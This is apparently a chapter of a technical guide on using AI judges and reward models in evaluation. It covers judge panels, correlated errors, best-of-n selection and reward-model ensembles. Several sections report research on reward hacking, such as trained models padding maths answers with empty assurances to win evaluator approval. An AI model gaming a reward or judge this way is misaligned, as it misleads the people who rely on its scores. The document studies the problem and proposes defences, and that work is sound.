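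Arawjo advises labelling at least 15, and preferably 30, random items for each group being compared. The judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2.

The savings are smaller when comparing two versions of the same system. Versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks where they differ help determine which is better. In Li's study, with test results for 80 tasks, adding a judge's verdicts through PPI++ narrowed the confidence interval from 14.9 points to 14.2. Li concludes that judges are useful for deciding which comparisons to check properly, and that the check should use fresh labels for both versions.

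### What 100 human labels achieved

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. A researcher who used only 100 human labels reported a false effect about 10% of the time. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels produced false effects in 30% to 38% of cases. With 100 human labels, one of the two correction methods they tested lowered the rate to about 5%.

However, the share of real effects that were missed or reversed was up to 60 percentage points higher with the corrections than with the uncorrected mixture. Even 1,000 human labels used alone left about a 20% overall risk of a wrong conclusion, though this was lower than for any method that used the models.

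This comparison somewhat favours human labels because the study also uses them as its standard of truth. A random sample of them therefore has no systematic bias, whereas a model's labels may be biased. The models also labelled some tasks poorly, which may be why their labels added so little to the corrections. Arawjo's simulations show clear gains, but only when the judge agrees reasonably well with human labels.

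Missed effects matter especially when a company wants to show that nothing has got worse. A small-sample test of whether a new chatbot gives more harmful replies than the old one will probably show no significant difference, even if the new chatbot is more dangerous. The company should therefore state in advance the largest increase in harmful replies it would accept, and claim success only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that limit.

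## Combining evaluators in a panel

A company with five judges can combine them in a panel instead of choosing one. Nobody can then pick a favourable judge, but the company still chooses the panel's members and the rule for combining their verdicts.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Under majority rule, an item passes if more than half of the judges pass it. If the judges give scores, the panel's score can be their mean or median. A weighted mean gives more influence to some judges, usually those that did best on a calibration set. A veto rule fails an item if a fixed number of judges fail it, even if all the others pass it.

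Suppose that a chatbot needs 70 points to pass and that five judges give it 40, 66, 72, 74 and 78:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Three of five judges give at least 70 | Pass |
| Median | 72 | Pass |
| Mean without the highest and lowest scores | 70.7 | Pass |
| Mean of all five scores | 66 | Fail |
| Weighted mean, counting the first two judges double | 62.3 | Fail |
| Veto by two judges | Two judges give less than 70 | Fail |

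The company could defend any of these rules. Leaving out the extreme scores protects the result from a judge that misread the task, but it also discards the score of the only judge that detected a real danger. Switching rules takes little effort. The evaluation tool in *LLM-FACETS* (2026) offers users the mean, the median, and trimmed and weighted averages. A company that chooses after seeing the scores is shopping again, so it has to put the rule and any weights in its frozen plan.

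A panel's membership also has to be fixed in advance. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) built all 63 possible panels from six models to check database queries written by AI, and the choice of panel significantly affected the results.

No rule for combining scores can remove a bias that all the judges share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judges scored diagnoses and agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage over the mean. But the panel was consistently stricter than human experts, and the researchers later calibrated it on 300 expert scores.

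The rule also determines how the panel trades false passes against false fails. Take the earlier example of five judges that each pass 90% of safe chatbots and 20% of unsafe ones. The table shows how often each rule gives the wrong verdict if the judges err independently, and if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.4 under the same model of shared errors as before:

| Passes required | Unsafe chatbot passes, independent | Safe chatbot fails, independent | Unsafe chatbot passes, correlation 0.4 | Safe chatbot fails, correlation 0.4 |
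|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge named in advance | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of five (shopping) | 67% | under 0.01% | 43% | 1.5% |
| Three of five (majority) | 5.8% | 0.9% | 17% | 7.5% |
| Four of five (veto by two) | 0.7% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 13% |
| All five (veto by one) | 0.03% | 41% | 3.9% | 24% |

Correlation between evaluators limits the benefit of a panel, just as it limits the gain from shopping among them. When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.4, the chance that a majority wrongly passes an unsafe chatbot rises from 5.8% to 17%, only slightly below the 20% chance for a single evaluator.

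A veto suits cases in which a false pass does much more harm than a false fail. Ullah and Serwadda required all their judges to approve a query because a wrong one can silently corrupt a company's data analysis, whereas a wrongly rejected one only goes to a human for review.

### Why a panel needs independent errors

The hope that more judges make a better panel rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that $k$ voters answer a yes-or-no question, that $k$ is odd, and that each voter is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

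$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the panel grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78% of the time, a panel of nine is right 90%, and a panel of 25 is right 98%.

A majority corrects one judge's mistake only if most of the other judges avoid it. If nine judges all mistake a sarcastic reply for a sincere one, their nine votes are no better than one. To see how much a panel loses this way, give each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every other item. Let $v$ be the variance of one judge's errors and $r$ the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the panel's average error adds up $k$ variances of $v$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $rv$, and divides the sum by $k^2$:

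$$\frac{kv + k(k-1)rv}{k^2} = \frac{v}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr)$$

The average error of $m$ independent judges would have a variance of $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the panel's number of effective votes:

$$m = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If $r$ is positive, this number stays below $1/r$ however many judges are added. At a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

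Asking the same judge several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.95 between repeated runs of a Qwen3 judge, which makes five votes worth about 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 was right on 46.3% of LLMBar's answer pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models also did worse than independent voters would have.

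### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective votes of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Each pair came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The 1,000 pairs included equal shares with low, moderate and high human disagreement.

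The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Its majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B.

Kohli also simulated a panel whose members made the same kinds of mistakes as the real judges at each of three levels of difficulty, but made them independently. The simulated panel was right 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only about 7% of this gap, even though judges tend to fail together on hard items. Dividing the items into ten levels of difficulty raised this to 13.5%.

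All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be from independent judges, whose unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases rather than about once in 11.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, since Kohli chose many pairs that divide people. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is known.

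Kohli tested several alternatives to a simple majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without using correct labels. It scored 70.7% on the sentence pairs, slightly worse than a simple majority. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with similar errors, closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on another dataset.

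Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and judges from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than the rest. With one judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the most accurate models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also increased the correlation between their errors.

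A much larger panel gives about the same result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three sets of language questions that Kohli used and found that they provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They also improved small panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing at most two whose errors duplicated those of other members. The replacements were individually much weaker, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. A company that searches for a panel this way needs labelled items for the search and fresh labelled items to check the result.

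### What effective votes leave out

Effective votes measure how much the judges' errors overlap, which is different from the panel's accuracy. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench and only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Five smaller open-weight judges had 2.77 effective votes, but their majority was right only 70.5% of the time, so their greater independence would be a poor reason for a company to prefer them.

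A mixed panel of those five judges and six leading models (the three above and three versions of Gemini) had 3.83 effective votes and was 91.5% accurate, still less accurate than the three-model panel. The mixed panel did best on a set of safety comparisons, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading models, but that set had only 300 pairs, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

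Correlated votes can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues analysed many samples of 100 pairs in two ways, counting either each vote or each pair as one observation. On one type of question, 28% of the samples showed a significant difference only when each vote counted as an observation. A company that reports a panel's result should therefore base its margin of error on the number of items.

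Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data. They tested this on eight fact-checking datasets, using 100 labelled examples for each to choose between a simple majority, a larger majority and two rules that account for errors the evaluators share. The procedure selected the simple majority every time, which makes it a sensible default for a company with no evidence for another rule.

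### The case for panels

Kohli compared the panel with the best judge, identified by scoring all nine against human labels. Most companies have to choose a judge without those scores, so the comparison is harsher on the panel than their choice would be. The nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so picking one at random would on average have been 4.5 points less accurate than using the panel. The best judge also changed with the dataset. Qwen3-32B came first on one and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, where it beat the panel by 6.5 points.

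Earlier work was more favourable to panels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did (a kappa of 0.76 compared with 0.63), and it cost about a seventh as much. The panel also narrowly beat its best member on two of three question sets and in ranking chatbots, which is a stronger result than Kohli's reading of the work, that panels beat the average judge.

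The panel's advantage over GPT-4 depended partly on the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.73. All these models are now old, and Verga and colleagues worked for Cohere, which makes Command R. Their stronger argument for a panel is that no judge was best in every setting, while the panel did well in all of them.

With enough labelled data, a panel can do better than a simple average of its judges' scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, had ten judges score AI-written text and measured how closely each method's ranking matched human experts' ranking. When the judges checked whether answers were supported by their sources, the rank correlation was 0.58 for the average of all ten and 0.63 for the best single judge. Weighting the judges to fit human scores gave 0.65. A system that predicted which judges would be reliable for each answer,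 and used only those, reached 0.68.

These gains are larger than Kohli's, perhaps because the ten judges included some much weaker models that deserved little weight. But the system that chooses judges for each answer is itself a model trained on human labels, so a company could retrain it until the panel gives the result the company wants. To prevent this, the company has to freeze the system along with the judges.

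### When most judges miss the same faults

Condorcet's theorem works in reverse if the judges are usually wrong, because a larger panel then makes the majority less accurate. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they were usually wrong about the invalid feedback, catching less than 25% of it.

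Accepting feedback only when at least eight of the 14 judges passed it caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had independently caught a quarter of it, the same rule would have caught only about 4%, so the judges' errors were probably correlated. Rejecting feedback when any four judges failed it caught 30.9%.

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. For six of the models they had human labels to check the estimates against:

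| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority, with 9.7% of verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority, with 3.5% missing | 4.8 |
| Veto by four of 14 judges, with 3.5% missing | 2.8 |
| Regression on human labels for five models | 1.2 |

Missing verdicts mattered so much because the majority rule required eight passes, which gave a missing verdict the same effect as a fail. The veto counted only explicit fails. With 14 judges, a veto by four gives the same result as requiring 11 passes unless some verdicts are missing, so a plan has to specify which rule applies.

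The veto's error was small even though it passed 69% of the invalid feedback and failed 4.5% of the valid feedback. About 93% of the feedback was valid, so these mistakes nearly cancelled out in the total. If only half had been valid, the same rates would have produced an estimate of 82%, an error of 32 points. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of vetoes, so a company can't simply copy that number for a different task.

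The regression uses the same relationship as the earlier correction for a judge's sensitivity and specificity, but it estimates the error rates of all 14 judges together. Human labels for some models tie those estimates to real error rates. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, and with labels for one model it was about the same as the best veto's. The 1.2-point error came from labelling five models and testing on the sixth, which is a fairer test than the veto had. The method assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's output. That assumption seems to have held well enough here, but it failed badly for the coding agents discussed earlier.

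### Sending cases to a person or a factual check

Disagreement between judges is a good reason to send a case to a human. In Kohli's study, the majority was wrong on 37% of the disputed items and 9% of the others. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), each pair of the four judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of conversations, mostly when the chatbot's behaviour was ambiguous. A person can settle such a case or find that the grading criteria don't cover it.

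Sending these cases to another AI judge helps much less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested cheap classifiers that passed their least certain cases to an LLM judge. Even with the best cut-off chosen in hindsight, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. On the cases that one classifier got wrong with the most confidence, the LLM judges made the same mistake 96% of the time.

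Agreement can be dangerous too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence, but a system that checks only disputed cases will never catch a mistake that all three share. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured the effect by asking three small models whether factual claims were true. Half the claims were true, and the other half contained an altered number, such as a wrong year. Zhou and Lin then let the same judges check some of the claims against a trusted source:

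| Claims checked against a source | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Those on which the judges disagreed | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| Those that a majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

Checking only the claims the judges disagreed on left 20.1% of the false claims accepted, because all three judges had accepted them. A panel of three larger models also unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims. Checking every claim that a majority had accepted caught the false ones with about half as many checks as checking everything, but it could not correct the majority's rejections of true claims.

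The perfect scores depended on sources that directly contradicted the false claims. In a test on scientific claims with a basic search tool, checking the accepted claims cut false passes from 21% to about 2%, but also cut the share of true claims accepted from 60% to about 30%. Sources also don't help much with claims that contradict themselves. Judges accepted 13.8% of the false claims of this kind when given sources, compared with 1.3% without them.

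A company can use its calibration set to decide how many unanimous passes people should check. If the judges pass the same bad items much more often than they would if their errors were independent, people should check every unanimous pass where a mistake would be serious. Otherwise they should still review a random sample, since new kinds of error may appear. The company should also plan to send disputed passes and disputed fails to the same reviewers. If people review only the fails, they will correct wrongful fails and leave wrongful passes in place, so the chatbot's score can only go up.

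## When a training process does the choosing

A company can publish an inflated score even if nobody picks among evaluators. When developers use a reward model to train a chatbot or to select among its responses, the process favours the highest-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates, even if nobody intends this.

### How a search finds overrated responses

The simplest process of this kind is best-of-n selection. The chatbot writes $n$ responses to a request $x$, a reward model $r$ scores them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score:

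$$y^* = \arg\max_{i} \, r(x, y_i)$$

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but selecting the top score can worsen the results if the reward model is flawed.

A response can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, just as a developer's highest-scoring variant on Arena can be better than the others, luckier, or both. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, error accounts on average for half of the top response's lead over the others.

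In that case, drawing more candidates still helps, though quality rises less than the scores do. But it can do harm if the reward model greatly overrates a few responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a stock phrase that earns 20 points although the response is worthless, and all other responses get accurate scores between 0 and 10. A worthless response wins 0.4% of the time with 4 candidates, 63% with 1,000, and 99% with 5,000. Quality rises at first and then falls sharply, while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization, or reward hacking.

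Training works by gradual adjustment. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a standard formula for the ideal result, in which the trained chatbot gives response $y$ a probability proportional to

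$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original chatbot's probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, that error alone makes the response 2.7 times as likely, relative to accurately scored responses, when $\beta = 1$, and 148 times as likely when $\beta = 0.2$.

A reward model or judge can agree fairly well with trusted labels and still choose badly. Landesberg tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, and its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. Much of that correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picking. A developer planning to use best-of-n selection should therefore measure agreement within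 each prompt.

### Searching responses and searching evaluators

A shopper keeps the response fixed and searches among evaluators. Best-of-n selection and training keep the evaluator fixed and search among responses. If $r_j(y_i)$ is evaluator $j$'s score for response $i$, the winning scores are:

| Process | What varies | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator shopping | The evaluator | $\max_j r_j(y)$ |
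| Best-of-n selection | The response | $\max_i r(y_i)$ |
| Both at once | The evaluator and the response | $\max_{i,j} r_j(y_i)$ |

When a training process may take the highest score among several evaluators, it selects among responses and evaluators at the same time. With 10 responses and 5 evaluators, it picks the highest of 50 scores, and each response keeps the highest score any evaluator gave it.

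Naming one primary evaluator in advance prevents shopping but not overoptimization. A frozen reward model makes the same mistakes throughout training, so the chatbot has time to learn to exploit them. If a company trained its chatbot against a reward model, that model's score is therefore weak evidence of the chatbot's quality, even if the company named the model in a dated plan.

### Rules for combining reward models

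One defence is to use several reward models together, which researchers call an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ reward models:

$$\text{mean: } \mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i \qquad \text{worst-case: } \min_i R_i$$

$$\text{uncertainty-weighted: } \mu - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} (R_i - \mu)^2$$

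The uncertainty-weighted score subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, so a response loses points when the reward models disagree about it. Suppose that three reward models give response A scores of 6, 6 and 6, and response B scores of 10, 5 and 4:

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6 | 10 | B |
| Mean | 6 | 6.33 | B |
| Median | 6 | 5 | A |
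| Minimum (worst-case) | 6 | 4 | A |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 6 | 5.64 | A |

The 10 decides the outcome under the maximum and the mean, even if it is a mistake. The other three rules choose A because two of the three reward models rate it higher than B.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste and colleagues' three rules are cases of one formula:

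$$-c \, \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/c}\right)$$

When $c$ is very large, this gives the mean, and as $c$ approaches zero it gives the minimum. In between, it is close to the uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 1/(2c)$. Removing both minus signs gives an optimistic version, which approaches the maximum as $c$ approaches zero. A process that takes the highest score therefore effectively rewards responses on which the evaluators disagree.

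The formula also shows a flaw in the variance penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, response B's uncertainty-weighted score is 2.9, which is lower than its score from any of the three reward models. The full formula gives 4.8. Small ensembles also measure variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five reward models, according to Hahami and colleagues.

The median and the minimum have a different weakness. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, which teaches them only how much better one response is than another. One reward model may therefore score every response to a particular request 5 points lower than the other models do. Its score would always be the minimum, so it alone would determine the choice. The mean avoids this problem because the offset lowers every response's mean by the same amount. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023)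 addresses the problem by adding a training term that pulls scores towards zero.

### The first experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human preferences. They trained five much smaller reward models on its labels, most often with 44 million parameters each, which differed only in their random seeds. To imitate disagreement between people, they also ran a version in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong. They then selected the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

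Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the large model's score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In best-of-n selection, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimization, but mean scoring did when the labels were noisy. In training, the first two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

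Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On Reddit summaries, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

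An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining worked best. The summaries it chose beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge.

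The ensembles did not remove errors that all their reward models shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Training had produced responses far from the original data, and the reward models all made similar mistakes on those responses.

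The experiment by Coste and colleagues could not have detected some of these failures. They used their large reward model to define what counted as a good response, so any mistake it shared with the small ones would have looked like an improvement.

### How overstatement grows with the search

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how far a search can inflate an ensemble's average score. Let $v$ be the variance of the average error, which equals one evaluator's error variance divided by the number of effective votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, or one with no heavier tails, the best of $K$ candidates is on average overrated by at most

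$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

plus any constant by which the ensemble overrates every response to that prompt. The proof is short. If $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the candidates' errors, then for any positive number $t$

$$\mathbb{E}\max_i z_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{t z_i} \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error cannot exceed the sum of all the exponentials. The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2 \ln K / v}$, which gives the bound.

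If each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the limits are:

| Ensemble | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Five evaluators, correlation 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited evaluators, correlation 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Searching 100 times as many candidates raises the limit by only 73%. Adding evaluators soon stops helping, because correlated errors cap the number of effective votes. These figures are upper limits. For 10 candidates and one evaluator, the limit is 2.1, but the expected maximum calculated earlier for normal errors is 1.54.

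The slow growth depends on large errors being very rare. The stock phrase that earned a worthless response 20 points would break this assumption. Training could also break it, because it changes the responses in reaction to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt, but only if large errors stay just as rare after each step. They acknowledge that this condition can fail during training.

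Their experiment shows that reducing overstatement does not guarantee good choices. A small model produced up to 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, which it rarely solved, and five evaluators scored the answers. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score found a correct one for 10% of the problems, while a perfect selector would have found one for about 37%. The best single evaluator found one for 7.5%, and the minimum and the variance penalty each did so for 10.8%. None of these rules differed significantly from the mean. Averaged over all possible panels, five evaluators overstated quality clearly less than single evaluators did, but chose correctly only 2.8 percentage points more often.

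### Errors that scores cannot reveal

Suppose three reward models each give a long answer 8 points and a short answer 6. The long answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three models add 3 points for length. The scores would be the same in both cases, so nobody can work out from the scores alone which is true.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Write evaluator $j$'s score as $q + e_j$, where $q$ is the response's quality and $e_j$ is the evaluator's error. For any amount $h$, which can differ from one response to the next,

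$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

No one can tell an error that all the evaluators share from a real difference in quality unless they have outside information or make a further assumption.

Disagreement between evaluators measures something else. If each evaluator's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u$, then for $J$ evaluators

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

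$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The shared part does not appear in the second formula. Evaluators can agree closely while making the same large mistake, or disagree widely while their average is nearly right. A variance penalty therefore protects against a mistake that one evaluator makes alone, but not one that they all make.

### When adding evaluators helps

Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat each reward model in an ensemble as a random draw from all those a training method could produce, and average $n$ of them. They show that as $n$ increases, the quality of a chatbot trained on this average approaches that of a chatbot trained on the average of all the models the method could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many reward models.

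The chatbot ends up as good as one trained on people's true preferences if the method's errors average out to zero, but if the method tends to overrate long answers, a larger ensemble will reproduce that bias more reliably. A developer also cannot use the rate to work out how many reward models are enough, because in the worst case the gap is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot weakens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

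In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) give an example of a shared error. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school maths problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the answer many times.

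Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model in training and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral. Accuracy still collapsed. The rewards are logarithms of probabilities, so one low probability lowers the average sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.31. The training must therefore have produced text that most of the evaluators rated highly. All four were small models, and stronger ones might have resisted such text for longer.

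### The cost of using the lowest score

Worst-case scoring is the strictest defence against a mistake by one evaluator, since a response scores well only if every evaluator gives it a high score. But it lets one faulty evaluator block a good response. Suppose response C scores 9, 9 and 3 because the third reward model misclassifies medical terms as dangerous content. Worst-case scoring ranks C below response A, which has three 6s, while every other rule in the table of combining rules ranks C above A.

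Adding evaluators makes this problem worse, as it does in a panel where any one judge has a veto. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) notes that if the set of reward models is too varied, the trained model stays almost identical to the original, because at least one of them may penalise any given change. If the set is too small, it may not include a good reward model.

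The experiments do not support using the minimum by default. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, although the more cautious rules did slightly better for smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Like a veto, the minimum is best kept for cases where a mistaken pass would do serious harm.

Another objection to ensembles is the expense of running several reward models, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls prohibitive for practical use. Coste and colleagues point out that fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model is fairly inexpensive. But such copies are more likely to share errors than the separately pretrained models that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

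### What an outside check adds

The check that takes the least work is to score the winner again. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that one fresh score removes the bias that comes from reusing the scores that picked the winner. If an evaluator has already scored every candidate three times, a developer can instead select with two of the scores and evaluate with the third, then rotate the roles and average the results. Both methods correct only for the evaluator's random variation, not for a fixed bias.

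A different evaluator can catch more errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with one LLM judge deciding which checklist criteria each answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judge's decisions during training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

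The developers could not have used the training score to decide when to stop, because it peaked at or near the end of every run. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

The panel used the same checklist as the training judge, so it could not catch flaws the checklist didn't cover. Even when training used a stronger judge, evaluators with the checklist preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

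A second language model may also share the first one's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that reason before answering improved according to a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, while those trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. The improvement accelerated sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps, probably because the models had learned effective ways to earn high rewards. A second judge's approval cannot show whether they were writing better answers or text that appeals to judges in general. Afrin and Shihab also compared two outside judges from different model families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge it used as the check.

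An evaluator with access to the correct answers avoids this problem. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable. Showing it the answers for only 1% still prevented most of the collapse. This may be because the model in training had no information about which problems these were, so an empty assurance on any problem risked being marked wrong.

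For open-ended questions, the nearest equivalent is fresh human labels on the responses the chatbot produces after training. Labels on its earlier responses may no longer apply, as with any new version of a chatbot. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this with a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences, retrained the small reward model and trained the chatbot again. Keeping the labels from every round worked best. Overoptimization decreased, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little remained after the fourth.

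Human labels contain errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single outside check looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share. Two checks with independent errors can distinguish these cases, but proving a useful limit on overstatement this way can take a lot of data. In their maths test, they had 80 pairs of answers and estimated they would need about 100,000.

An outside check also loses its independence if developers repeatedly use it to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, just as a calibration set does once a company has used it to choose a judge. To evaluate the finished chatbot, the company should therefore have people label its responses to prompts that were not used in training or selection.

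## Checking a verdict that someone else cites

Editors, teachers, judges and reviewers often receive a single automated verdict from someone with an interest in the outcome. Suppose a subscriber complains to a magazine editor that an AI detector rated one of the magazine's essays "98% AI". The complaint looks the same whether the subscriber tried one detector or ten, because the subscriber can leave out any that cleared the essay. The editor therefore needs more evidence than the verdict, and can start with the easiest checks.

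### How many tries, and who chose

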